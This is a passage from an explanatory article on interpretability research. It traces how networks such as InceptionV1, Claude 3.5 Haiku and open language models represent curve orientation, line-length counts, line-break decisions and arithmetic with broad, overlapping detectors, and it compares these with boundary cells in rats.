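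The weights show that the layer after the high-low frequency detectors discards some of the available information. Of the twenty neurons in that layer most strongly connected to these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Many of those eight respond about equally whichever side has the fine texture. For instance, one detector of vertical boundaries receives strong positive input both from neurons that prefer fine texture on the left and from neurons that prefer it on the right. This is reasonable for finding an object's edge, but it merges angles 180 degrees apart, which the earlier neurons had distinguished.

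Olah and colleagues found that the curve detectors feed neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. A circle detector needs input from arcs facing different ways at different places around a ring. Broad curve detectors may be good enough, because each one only has to detect that the arc at its position faces roughly the right way. Detecting a spiral might require more precise information about orientation, but a connection between two neurons doesn't show how precisely the later one distinguishes orientations.

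The OpenAI team built an early prototype of a readout that adjusted the shape of a smooth line until it activated the curve neurons in the right places, and used it to trace outlines in photographs. The neurons' combined activity evidently contains enough information to guide a fairly detailed drawing, but InceptionV1 may not extract the same information when it classifies an image. The team also expected classical curve-tracing methods to perform better than its prototype.

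Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that curve detectors exist, but none tests whether the network combines the detectors' outputs to get a more precise orientation. To test this directly, a researcher could first estimate the orientation of drawn curves from all ten outputs and compare the error with that of the best single neuron. The researcher could then change the ratio between two neighbouring outputs while keeping their sum fixed, and check whether later shape detectors respond as they would to a slightly rotated curve. This second step would be a form of activation patching, and Nanda's list of open problems also includes whether activation patching works on Inception.

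## How does a language model count the characters in a line?

InceptionV1 can recognise many objects without an exact estimate of any curve's orientation, but small errors matter more when a language model predicts line breaks. If a document breaks its lines at 50 characters and the model misjudges the length of the current line by three characters, it will often predict the next break one word too early or too late. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic chose this task for their October 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

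Language models learn to wrap text because their training data include text with fixed line widths, such as source code, email archives and court rulings. But a model receives each token only as an ID number. The input doesn't include the token's letters or the position of the right-hand margin.

In one test prompt, wrapped to 50 characters, the last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 more with the space before it and the full stop after it, so a line break should come first. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. To get both cases right, the model must estimate how many characters are already in the line. A separate step, with its own attention heads, then compares this estimate with the line width. The model must also compare the estimate with the length of the next word.

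For a larger test, the team took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line of a text it predicted breaks in the correct places with high probability.

### Ten broad features

The researchers first looked for features whose activity depended on the position in the line. They used a 10-million-feature *crosscoder*, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that works across several layers. They noticed two features on the word "called" in the example, one that seemed to be active when the line was 35 to 55 characters long and another when it was 45 to 65. They then averaged every feature's activity at each character count and found ten features with smooth, overlapping tuning curves.

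Features that peak at higher counts are active over a wider range of counts. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between their peaks. The team closely reconstructed the model's average activations for all 150 counts using only these ten features, though the reconstruction has slight kinks near the features' own directions.

Two features are active at a time, so the ten features overlap little more than they must to cover 150 counts. The simplest explanation for broad detectors on a line, that there are few of them, therefore fits well here. But the number ten comes from the crosscoder, and the model itself may not divide the range this way.

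### A curve in six dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues traced the representation manifold for the count by averaging the residual stream at an early layer separately for each count from 1 to 150. This gave them 150 points in a high-dimensional space. They then used *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which the points vary most, and found that six directions accounted for 95% of the variance. The points form a continuous, twisting curve in those six dimensions, which resembles a helix when plotted in the first three.

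The model uses this small subspace to wrap text. When the researchers ablated its main directions at a single early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. For comparison, they also ablated the same number of random directions. Replacing the count with a different one also changes where the model breaks the line.

To measure how precise the representation is, the team trained *probes*, simple models that predict a quantity from a network's activations. A set of 150 probes, one for each possible count, had a typical error of 5 characters after the model's second layer. That is much smaller than the range of about 20 characters over which a single feature near the middle of a short line is active, but still too large to settle close cases, such as whether a word one character too long will fit.

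A second kind of probe, which predicts the count as a weighted sum of the activations, gave a similar result. Its *R*² was 0.985, meaning that its predictions accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the true counts. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, their standard deviation would be about 43 characters, so the probe's typical error would be 43 × √0.015, or about 5 characters.

### Why not a straight line?

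A weighted sum can read the count even if the model stores it along a helix, as long as the helix keeps rising in one direction. Similarly, the height of a point on an upright spring is enough to work out how far along the wire it is. The success of a weighted sum therefore doesn't show that the model stores the count as a distance along a single direction.

It would be hard to keep 150 values apart on a straight line. If neighbouring counts must be some minimum distance apart to stand out from the noise, then on a line that starts at zero, the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Such large differences in length are a problem for a transformer, partly because each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it, which removes most of the difference between a long vector and a short one that point the same way.

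When vectors have a maximum length, counts can be spaced farther apart along a curve than along a straight line. If the maximum is 1, the longest straight line is 2 units long, so 150 evenly spaced counts would be about 0.013 apart. Around a circle of radius 1, they would be about 0.042 apart. For noise of a fixed size, Fisher information grows with the square of this distance, so the circle would carry about ten times as much information about small changes in the count.

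Curvature also lets the model rotate the whole set of counts at once, which it does when it compares the current count with the line width.

### Why the curve ripples

Extra dimensions allow a longer curve, but the curve has to bend back and forth to fit. Ideally, neighbouring counts would have similar vectors, so that a small error does little harm, and distant counts would have unrelated vectors, at right angles to one another. This is easy with 150 dimensions, but six dimensions have room for only six directions at right angles, so distant counts have to share them.

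The best compromise is easiest to calculate if the counts form a closed loop, with 150 next to 1. Any pattern of similarity that depends only on the distance between two counts is then a sum of cosine waves, and the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the strongest waves. With five dimensions and a very narrow ideal pattern, the similarity between two counts that are *d* apart is

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5, where θ = 2.4° × *d*

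The similarity is 1 for identical counts and falls to 0 at a distance of 30 and −0.25 at about 44. It then returns to 0 at 60 and rises to 0.2 at 75, on the far side of the loop. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound *ringing*, after a similar effect in signal processing. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, each probe responds most strongly to its own count, less to counts a moderate distance away, and slightly more again to counts further away.

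The formula also explains the shape of the curve. One pair of coordinates traces a circle once as the count runs from 1 to 150, and a second pair traces a circle twice. In a three-dimensional plot, the faster motion appears as a ripple on a circle. This ripple makes the curve √2 times as long as the plain circle, so neighbouring counts are about 0.059 apart and the Fisher information is doubled. But it also makes some distant counts slightly similar, a milder form of the folding that can cause large errors in codes made of periodic detectors.

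Ripples also appear in a simulation whose rules don't involve waves. The researchers placed 100 points on the surface of a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. Adding dimensions or narrowing the zone of attraction made the ripples stronger. On the language model's actual curve, a set of cosine and sine waves captures at most 10% less of the variance than the best set of the same number of directions, even though the waves don't account for the widening ranges. Gorton had earlier seen similar ripples in the curve-detector features of InceptionV1.

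### How one attention head counts

The model builds the count from the lengths of individual tokens. Each token enters the network as a learned vector called its *embedding*, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku the embeddings already reflect how many characters a token has. Attention heads then combine this information across the line. Their outputs affect the character count four times as much as the outputs of the blocks of neurons between the attention layers.

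Attention heads are poorly suited to adding up token lengths. A head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens and outputs a weighted average of what it copies from them, and an average doesn't grow with the number of tokens. The head can get around this by using the last newline (the token that marks a line break).

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simplified attention head. Suppose each token since the newline receives 5% of the head's attention, and the newline receives the rest but contributes nothing to the output. If each token contributes its length, ten tokens of 4 characters produce an output of 0.05 × 40, or 2, and fifteen produce 3. The output is proportional to the number of characters only up to 20 tokens, because those tokens together receive all of the head's attention.

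The heads in the model's first layer use the newline in a similar way, but each covers a different part of the line. Two numbers describe a head: *s*, the number of tokens for which it attends only to the newline, and *r*, the largest number of recent tokens over which it later spreads its attention. It works as follows:

1. For the first *s* tokens of a line, the head puts all its attention on the newline. A typical token has about 4 characters, so the head writes an estimate of about 4*s* characters.
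2. After that, its attention spreads to the most recent tokens, and the newline's share shrinks. The output is a mixture of the estimates for the two ends of this stage.
3. When the newline is out of reach, the line must contain at least *s* + *r* tokens, and the head writes an estimate of about 4(*s* + *r*) characters.

When the head attends to ordinary tokens, it also raises its estimate if they are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter.

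With *s* = 4 and *r* = 8, the head writes an estimate of 16 characters at the start of the line and 48 once it no longer attends to the newline. If its attention moves away from the newline at a steady rate, half of it is still on the newline 8 tokens into the line. The estimate is then 32, halfway between 16 and 48, which is 4 characters per token. The head therefore tracks the length of the line quite well between 4 and 12 tokens. Outside that range, its estimate stays at 16 or 48.

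A real head that the researchers examined in detail roughly follows this pattern. For about 4 tokens after a newline, it attends to the newline, promoting counts of 5 to 20 and suppressing counts of 30 to 80. When the newline is too far back, it defaults to about 40 characters, not 48. The researchers attribute this default to a span of about 8 tokens, each averaging about 5 characters including spaces. If the tokens it attends to have fewer than 4 characters, the head promotes counts of 10 to 35 and suppresses those above 40. Tokens of 5 or more characters have the opposite effect.

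The method depends on finding the right newline, and some unusual character sequences can mislead it by drawing the heads' attention elsewhere.

### How several heads add up

Heads with different values of *s* change their outputs at different points in the line. The table applies the simplified rule to three heads that all have *r* = 8, on a line made of 4-character tokens:

| Tokens since the newline | Head with *s* = 4 | Head with *s* = 10 | Head with *s* = 16 |
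|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 40 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 40 | 64 |
| 11 | 44 | 44 | 64 |
| 14 | 48 | 56 | 64 |
| 20 | 48 | 72 | 80 |
| 30 | 48 | 72 | 96 |

Several of these estimates are badly wrong on their own. After 3 tokens, the line has 12 characters, but the third head's output corresponds to 64, which only means that the line has no more than 16 tokens. The outputs are more useful in combination. In the row for 14 tokens, the first head has reached its maximum, so the line has at least 12 tokens. The third is still at its minimum, so the line has at most 16. The second head is between its limits, and its output of 56 shows that the line has exactly 14.

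Each first-layer head in the model writes along its own nearly straight line in the residual stream. These lines point in different directions, so adding the heads' outputs does more than average their estimates. As the line of text gets longer, the first head's output moves the sum in one direction, then the second head's output moves it in another. The sum therefore follows a bent path, which is the beginning of the curve in six dimensions.

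A single head couldn't produce such a curve from straight inputs, because its output is a linear mixture of what it copies. Heads in the second layer receive the first layer's curved estimate as well as the token lengths, so their outputs can be curved. The sum of these outputs gives a sharper estimate of the count, and the representation keeps sharpening over the next two layers.

The five main heads in the first layer predict the character count with an *R*² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. If the counts were evenly spread, these figures would correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 7.5 characters. Because the second set has both more heads and a second layer, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to the improvement.

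Adding heads can't correct an error they all share, such as one from an embedding that misrepresents a token's length. Estimating characters from the number of tokens also becomes less reliable as a line grows. Four tokens contain 14 characters if they average 3.5 and 22 if they average 5.5, a difference of 8. For twelve tokens, the difference is 24. The length correction should remove part of this error, but a head can apply it only to the tokens it attends to. That may be one reason the features for higher counts are broader.

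### Do open models count characters too?

Outside researchers can't examine the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but several groups have looked for the same representation in models with downloadable weights. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents to 150 characters per line. At each place where a line should end, they checked whether the model's top prediction contained a line break.

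The GPT-2 models were right only 12% to 20% of the time. Gemma-2 models scored 71% to 78%, Gemma-3 models 64% to 75%, and Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters 61% to 68%. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Pythia-410m scored 64% and the much larger GPT-2 XL scored 20%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matter more, such as how much wrapped text they contain, but they didn't train models to test this. The scores understate how well the models count, because a model with a perfect count can still miss a line break if it predicts a shorter next word.

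The researchers then trained a linear probe at every layer of seven models to predict the number of characters since the last line break. The table shows the best layer for each model:

| Model | Best layer | *R*² of the probe | Line breaks predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | not given |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 36% |
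| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 64–75% (whole family) |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 12–20% (whole family) |

The count is harder to read than in Claude 3.5 Haiku and becomes readable in later layers. Even the best result, for Gemma-2-9B, corresponds to a typical error of about 16 characters on evenly spread counts, compared with about 5 for Haiku after two layers. The comparison is approximate because the Haiku texts had many different widths.

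A model with a readable character count also doesn't necessarily wrap text well. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher *R*² than Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer of the line breaks. Gemma-3-4B has a low *R*², although it belongs to a family that wraps text well.

One explanation for the Gemma-3-4B result is that a linear probe is the wrong tool. If the counts lay on a circle, for instance, the value along any single direction would not keep rising with the count, so a weighted sum couldn't recover the count even if each count had its own point on the circle. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did find detectors with clear peaks in Gemma 3 4B, at layer 20. They studied eight features that each respond most at a particular position in the line, and seven of them closely follow the tuning curve of a single neuron.

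Sinii and Balagansky found similar hill-shaped features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The peaks of the 20 features that varied most with position covered almost the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often did not show their connection with position, which became clear only from their tuning curves.

The activations of most open models also form a smooth curve, but in fewer dimensions than in Haiku. In every model except GPT-2, three directions account for at least 94% of the variance. In Sinii and Balagansky's analysis at T-Tech, the curves for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B make one turn about every 155 characters, close to the line width of 150. They tested only one width, so it isn't clear whether the curves would turn at the same rate on shorter lines. The match may also be partly due to the method, because the main components of a smooth curve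 tend to be slow waves that fit the range under study.

Their results are correlations, which don't show that a model uses the curve. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B does. The count was easiest to read at layer 5, with an *R*² of 0.86 for counts from 20 to 150. Three directions held 96.8% of the variance. Two of them traced a rotation and the third rose almost steadily with the count, forming a curve shaped like a spring. Ablating these three directions made the model's line breaks much less accurate at every width tested, while ablating three random directions had little or no effect.

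Llama-3.1-8B is not especially good at the task. Its first predicted line break missed the correct place by an average of 13.5 characters across line widths of up to 300 characters. The average error was 32.9 characters when the context contained only one to three earlier lines, so much of the difficulty may be in working out the line width rather than in counting.

### Which other quantities form a curve?

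If such curves are a general solution, models should also use them for other ordered quantities. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined four of these quantities in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B: bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, row and column position in a table, and the size of numbers.

The results were clearest for table columns, where probes were at least 98% accurate and activations varied mainly in one direction. But for the size of numbers, activations spread over four or five directions in no clear order, and none of the leading features rose or fell steadily with size.

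For bracket depth, one direction holds more than 90% of the variance, which Bassi and Tomar also count as a success, but this is weak evidence for a graded count. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and depth 0 stands apart from them. A single detector for "not inside any brackets" could produce much the same result. On new examples, the probes identified the correct depth only 53% to 57% of the time.

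The number of directions needed to represent a quantity is also a poor test of whether it forms a curve. It takes six directions to capture 95% of the variance in Haiku's activations for character count, yet those activations follow a single curve from 1 to 150. A quantity that needs several directions may lie on a curve that bends more.

### The missing heads

None of these studies traced the attention heads that build the count in an open model. Bassi and Tomar measured how heads rearrange the representations of four quantities, but character count wasn't one of them. The account of heads that use the newline as a starting point, each with its own *s* and *r*, is therefore based only on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

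Open models may not count in the same way. In most of them, the position is easiest to read several layers after the point where Haiku already has a good estimate, which would allow for more steps and a larger role for neurons. The neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski found at layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B could help compute the count, or they could respond to a count that earlier layers computed. To find out, researchers could measure how strongly each early head attends to the last newline as a line grows, then ablate the heads whose attention fades at different points. They could start with the maps that Gurnee and colleagues published of how features influence one another during a line break in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

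## How does a language model sense that a line is almost full?

A count of 42 characters is useful only if the model can compare it with the line width. In the "aluminum" example the width is 50, so 8 characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues traced this comparison in Claude 3.5 Haiku to attention heads they call *boundary heads*.

The model stores the line width at the newline tokens, as the number of characters between one newline and the next. A boundary attention head attends from the current token back to the newline, most strongly when the line is nearly full.

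### Matching the count with the width

Every attention head has a query matrix, which turns the residual stream at the current token into one vector, and a key matrix, which turns the residual stream at each earlier token into another. The head's score for an earlier token is the dot product of the two vectors, which for vectors of a given length is largest when they point the same way. The *softmax* function then converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1.

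Suppose that counts and widths lie on the same circle, at 2.4 degrees per character, so that 150 characters make a full turn. Suppose also that the query matrix rotates every count forward by 12 degrees, or 5 characters. A count of 45 then lands at 120 degrees, which is where the key for a width of 50 lies. A count of 75 lands on the key for a width of 80. For count *i* and width *k*, the score is

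cos(2.4° × (*k* − *i* − 5))

The score for a character count and a line width peaks when 5 characters remain, whatever the width. If the model stored both numbers as distances along a straight line, the score would depend on their product. A count of 45 in a 50-character line would score 2,250, while a count of 50 in an 80-character line would score 4,000, even though the second line has 30 characters left and the first has only 5.

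A single circle gives a coarse comparison, because a mismatch of 10 characters lowers the score by only 9%. If the curve has two more pairs of coordinates that turn two and three times as fast, and the query matrix rotates each pair by the corresponding angle, the same mismatch lowers the score by 37%. This requires a linear map that shifts every point along the curve. Gurnee and colleagues point out that such a map exists for a curve built from circular waves, but not for most strongly curved ones.

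To look for the rotation in Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for the line width. They compared the directions of these probes with those of the count probes using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the residual stream, each count is most similar to the equal width, but the highest similarity is only about 0.25. After the boundary head's query and key matrices transform the probes, each count is most similar to a slightly larger width, and the highest similarity is close to 1. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

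The ripples in the curve also create weaker matches at the wrong distances. Softmax largely suppresses them, because it exaggerates the differences between scores.

### Why one head is not enough

A head outputs a weighted mixture of what it copies, so a boundary head's output moves along a nearly straight line as the newline's share of attention grows. If that share peaks before the line of text is full and then falls, the output moves back along the same path, so two distances on opposite sides of the peak give the same output. This is why one of Haiku's boundary heads gives similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters remain.

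Haiku has three boundary heads in the same layer, each with a different offset. The output of head 0 varies most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20. Head 1 varies most between 10 and 20, and head 2 between 5 and 15. Other layers contain similar sets of about three heads.

The table below uses invented numbers that follow these ranges. Head 0 pushes the residual stream up, head 1 pushes it right, and head 2 pushes it left. The last column gives the horizontal and vertical position of the sum.

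| Characters remaining | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | (−8, 0) |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 9 | (−8, 5) |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 5 | (−4, 9) |
| 15 | 8 | 5 | 1 | (4, 8) |
| 17 | 5 | 7 | 1 | (6, 5) |
| 20 | 1 | 9 | 1 | (8, 1) |

Head 0 doesn't distinguish 5 from 17. Head 1 gives the same output for 0, 5 and 10, and head 2 gives the same output for 15, 17 and 20. But the sum of the heads' outputs is different in every row, and the sums form an arch. The real heads behave much like this. Each one's output is almost one-dimensional, but their sums are evenly spaced along a curve in a plane. That plane captures 92% of the variance in the model's representation of characters remaining.

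### How many heads does the task need?

Gurnee and colleagues say the model uses several heads here, as it does for counting, because one head can't make a curve from inputs that barely bend. After finding one boundary head, they predicted there would be others and found them. Identical heads would also have fitted that prediction, so the differences between the heads' offsets are better evidence for the argument than the number of heads.

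A single head can still give a different output for every distance if its match peaks at the end of the line or beyond it, because its attention should then keep rising until the line is full. The study's appendix shows a boundary head with this kind of offset, which aligns each count with a smaller width. Neurons in a later layer could then bend the straight output into a curve. Gurnee and colleagues allow for this, since they make their argument only for a representation built without neurons.

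Such a head would still be imprecise wherever its attention changes slowly. Heads with different offsets can have attention that changes quickly in different places, so precision is the better reason for having several. Three heads aren't required, though. In the invented table, heads 0 and 2 alone would keep all six rows distinct, but the points for 10 and 15 would be about half as far apart as with all three.

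As with counting, adding more heads can't correct an error they all share, such as a wrong estimate of the width. Suppose the previous line has 46 characters and the next word, which has 7 letters, didn't fit. The width could then be anything from 46 to 53. If the model estimates 48 when the true width is 52, every boundary head that uses this estimate will be off by the same 4 characters. Earlier lines narrow the range, but Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines them. It might use the longest line so far or an average that gives recent lines more weight.

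### Which steps have experiments tested?

The evidence for the rotation comes from the geometry of the weights and probes. The ranges come from recording the heads' outputs on wrapped text. Neither method changes anything inside the model.

When the researchers ablated the result of this step, the plane that represents characters remaining, the model got worse mainly at predicting line breaks, as it did when they ablated the count. In the "aluminum" prompt, they also replaced the average activation for the true number of characters remaining with the average for a different number, which changed how strongly the model predicted a line break.

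These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the plane. They are weaker evidence about the boundary heads, because they change the total of everything the model writes in the plane. Gurnee and colleagues report no experiment in which they removed one boundary head on its own, so the evidence that each head supplies precision in its own range comes from the recordings. One could test this claim by replacing head 2's output with its average, which should do the most damage when 5 to 15 characters remain.

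### Countdown heads in Llama

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar arrangement in the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to write sentences with a given word count and last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, almost every sentence had exactly the right length.

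To find where the model uses the target length, researchers patched activations from a prompt with a shorter target into one with a longer target. Patching the token "-word", which follows the number in the prompt, made the model much more likely to write the last word early. The effect was strong when they patched anywhere from about layer 4 to layer 18 and almost disappeared after that, which suggests that attention heads in layer 18 read the target from that token.

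Three heads in layer 18 produce noticeable output. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another becomes active around the middle, and the third peaks just before the end. Their combined output grows smoothly as the end approaches.

The same heads work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length and then a third, and the model predicted that the third would end at about the same length. When they patched the closing delimiters of the first two strings with activations from shorter strings, the model predicted a correspondingly shorter length. In this task, the keys for target lengths and the queries for current positions lie on aligned curves with ripples, as in Haiku.

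All three heads share one key matrix, so any differences in where they attend must come from their query matrices. Two of the heads match best when the position roughly equals the target length. The third matches each position with a longer target, which fits its earlier activity. The rotation explains why the third head is offset from the other two, but it doesn't clearly explain why those two peak at different times.

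This is useful evidence that the mechanism isn't limited to Haiku or to line breaks, although two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study. Like that study, this one doesn't isolate the effect of each head. Patching the target length changes the input to all three heads at once, and the researchers did not remove any head individually.

Evidence from other open models is thinner. T-Tech and Todd and colleagues studied the character count but not the heads that compare it with the line width. Bassi and Tomar looked for heads that "twist" a representation. In Qwen3-4B, they found some heads that strongly rearranged indentation levels while keeping them in order, and others that rearranged the sizes of numbers without keeping the order. But their score measures how much a head's query matrix changes the distances between values. A pure rotation changes none of these distances,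 so a perfect boundary head could score zero. Finding such a head requires comparing the queries for one quantity with the keys for the other.

### Deciding whether to break the line

The last step is to compare the space remaining with the length of the word that the model expects to write next.

About a third of the way through Haiku, boundary heads activate features that don't depend on the next word. Some later features do depend on it, and are active only when the most likely next word is too long for the line. These raise the score of a line break. Other later features are active when the word just fits, and they lower that score. In the "aluminum" example, the most influential feature behind the model's prediction favours a break. Its two largest inputs are a feature for writing "aluminum" and one for being near the boundary.

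Gurnee and colleagues examined the geometry of this step about 90% of the way through the model. They averaged the activations for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next word, from 1 to 15 characters. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and bend only moderately.

The model represents the word's length and the space remaining on the line in perpendicular directions, so the two numbers stay separate when it adds their vectors. If both numbers moved the residual stream in the same direction, a 2-character word with 8 characters remaining would look the same as an 8-character word with 2 remaining. With perpendicular directions, each pair of numbers has its own point in a plane, and a straight line divides the words that fit from those that are too long. A neuron can compute which side a point is on with one weighted sum, in effect the word's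 length minus the space remaining.

The researchers built such a flat boundary from the averages, in three dimensions, and tested it on real text. Its *AUC* was 0.91, which means that if we pick at random one place where a line break comes next and one where it doesn't, the boundary gives the first a higher score 91% of the time. Guessing would get 50%. Some of the errors come from the simplified boundary and some from Haiku's wrong predictions of the next word.

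Gurnee and colleagues did not test this boundary with an intervention, as they did the plane for characters remaining, so the model could make the decision in a more complicated way. The model must do something more for words that span several tokens, because it has to account for the whole word's length before writing the first token. They did not find out how it does this.

A comparison of Haiku's predictions for the same text with and without line breaks ruled out one broader method, in which the model would take the probability of every word that is too long and add it to the probability of a line break. At the end of a line, the two sets of predictions differed too much to fit this method.

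### Why are the detectors broad?

Narrow detectors are usually more precise for a one-dimensional quantity with independent noise, yet each boundary head's response varies over 10 characters or more. This is probably because heads compare vectors using dot products, and a dot product between points on a smooth curve can't change faster than the curve's fastest wave allows. In the simplified calculation with three pairs of coordinates, the score stays above half its peak for about 12 characters on either side.

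Softmax can narrow a head's response, but only up to a point. If the count is off by several characters on some lines, a head with a very narrow range will respond at the wrong distances on those lines, so its tuning curve, averaged over many lines, will still be broad.

A set has only about three heads, so each one also has to vary over a long stretch for the set to cover 20 characters. This breadth doesn't hurt the later decision, since having 8 or 9 characters remaining should lead to the same choice for most words. That meets Hinton and colleagues' condition for useful coarse coding, that neighbouring values should have similar effects.

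So boundary heads are probably broadly tuned because the model compares two numbers using few heads and few dimensions, and the differences between the heads' offsets recover much of the precision. Researchers could test this by training small models with different numbers of heads on wrapped text and checking whether the tuning curves narrow as heads are added.

### Boundary cells in animals

Gurnee and colleagues compare the features activated by boundary heads to boundary cells in the brain, which respond at particular distances from a wall. They cite a 2008 study of border cells in rats. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* distinguishes classical border cells, which fire when an animal is close to a boundary, from boundary vector cells, which fire at specific distances and directions from one. Boundary vector cells match Haiku's features more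 closely.

In *Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields* (2024), Muessig, Ribeiro Rodrigues and colleagues recorded 517 neurons in four adult rats. The neurons were in the subiculum, part of the brain's memory and navigation system, and 187 were classified as boundary vector cells. Most of these cells were tuned to short distances from a boundary, but some were tuned to distances of up to half the width of the enclosure. Cells tuned to distances above 10 centimetres had broader tuning curves.

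The brain may also add up such responses. *(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum* (Lever, 2026) describes a model of *place cells*, which fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. O'Keefe and Burgess proposed the model before anyone had identified boundary vector cells. In the model, each place cell adds up to four broad tuning curves, each centred on a particular distance from one wall, and fires if the total is high enough. One input might peak 10 centimetres from the north wall and another 30 centimetres from the east wall.

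In that model, though, each input measures the distance to a different wall, so the sum locates the animal in two dimensions. Haiku's boundary heads all measure the same distance, and adding their outputs makes that measurement more precise.

Direction matters in the brain but has no equivalent in a line of text. Muessig and colleagues found that the cells' preferred directions lined up with the walls of a square enclosure and were spread evenly in a circular one. Physical boundaries can also appear in the middle of a space. In *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum* (2014), Stewart, Jeewajee and colleagues inserted a barrier into an enclosure, and most cells that fired near the enclosure's edge gained a second firing area.

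The biggest difference is that a rat can see or touch a wall, whereas Haiku has to infer the margin from earlier lines and compare it with a running count. The recordings from rats don't show that boundary vector cells make this comparison, and researchers still disagree about what produces the cells' responses. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* proposes that the responses come from animals' predictable movements, particularly their habit of running alongside walls, rather than from inputs tuned to fixed distances. Similar tuning curves in a rat and a language model could therefore have different causes.

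## Does arithmetic in neural networks rest on many rough detectors?

Language models seem to do simple arithmetic largely with rough detectors, each of which narrows the answer only to a broad set of numbers. They do this even though arithmetic requires an exact answer, whereas a model that misjudges the space left on a line by one character will still break most lines correctly. Researchers disagree about how closely the detectors are coordinated.

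### Two hundred neurons per layer

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that the open model Llama3-8B uses to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. The neurons in the second half of the model then compute the answer at that position.

The researchers patched these neurons one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the answer. They kept the top 200 in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and ablated the other neurons in those layers. On prompts the intact model had answered correctly, the right answer's score stayed close to normal.

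Many of the 200 neurons have a simple pattern of activity. One neuron in layer 24 is most active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a particular remainder, when a number contains certain digits, or when the two numbers are equal. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one such pattern. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron follows its own simple rule and slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it.

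The 91% figure depends on how strict the matching is. If a pattern fits 1,000 prompts, a neuron counts as a match when at least 60% of the 1,000 prompts that activate it most fit the pattern. Half of all numbers are even, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would already reach about 50% on "first number even". A neuron is much less likely to reach 60% by chance for a narrow range of results, so a label such as "result between 150 and 180" is better evidence of what a neuron does than "first number even".

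### Narrowing down 226 − 68

Four detectors are enough to single out the answer to 226 − 68. The range detector in the table is the neuron from layer 24, and the other three illustrate types that the researchers found:

| Detector | Numbers left |
|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 150, 151, 152, …, 180 (31 numbers) |
| Result is even | 150, 152, 154, …, 180 (16 numbers) |
| Result leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 158, 168, 178 |
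| Result leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 158 |

A second range detector could replace the last one. If it responded to results between 130 and 160, it would also leave only 158.

Real neurons add to the scores of some answers and subtract from others, rather than ruling numbers out, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. If each of the four detectors adds one point to every number that fits it, 158 gets 4 points, but 152, 168, 173 and 188 each get 3. With such small leads, the strength of each contribution matters. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong matched more neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

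The table also omits some of the computation. All four detectors respond to a property of the result, which the model doesn't yet have, so each must derive that property from 226 and 68. Rough size is easy, because a neuron can subtract one approximate size from another. Remainders are harder, although they depend only on the remainders of the two inputs. For example, 226 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, and 68 leaves 3. The difference is −2, and adding 5 gives the result's remainder, 3. Small networks that learn only remainder arithmetic suggest how neurons might do this.

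### Adding on a circle

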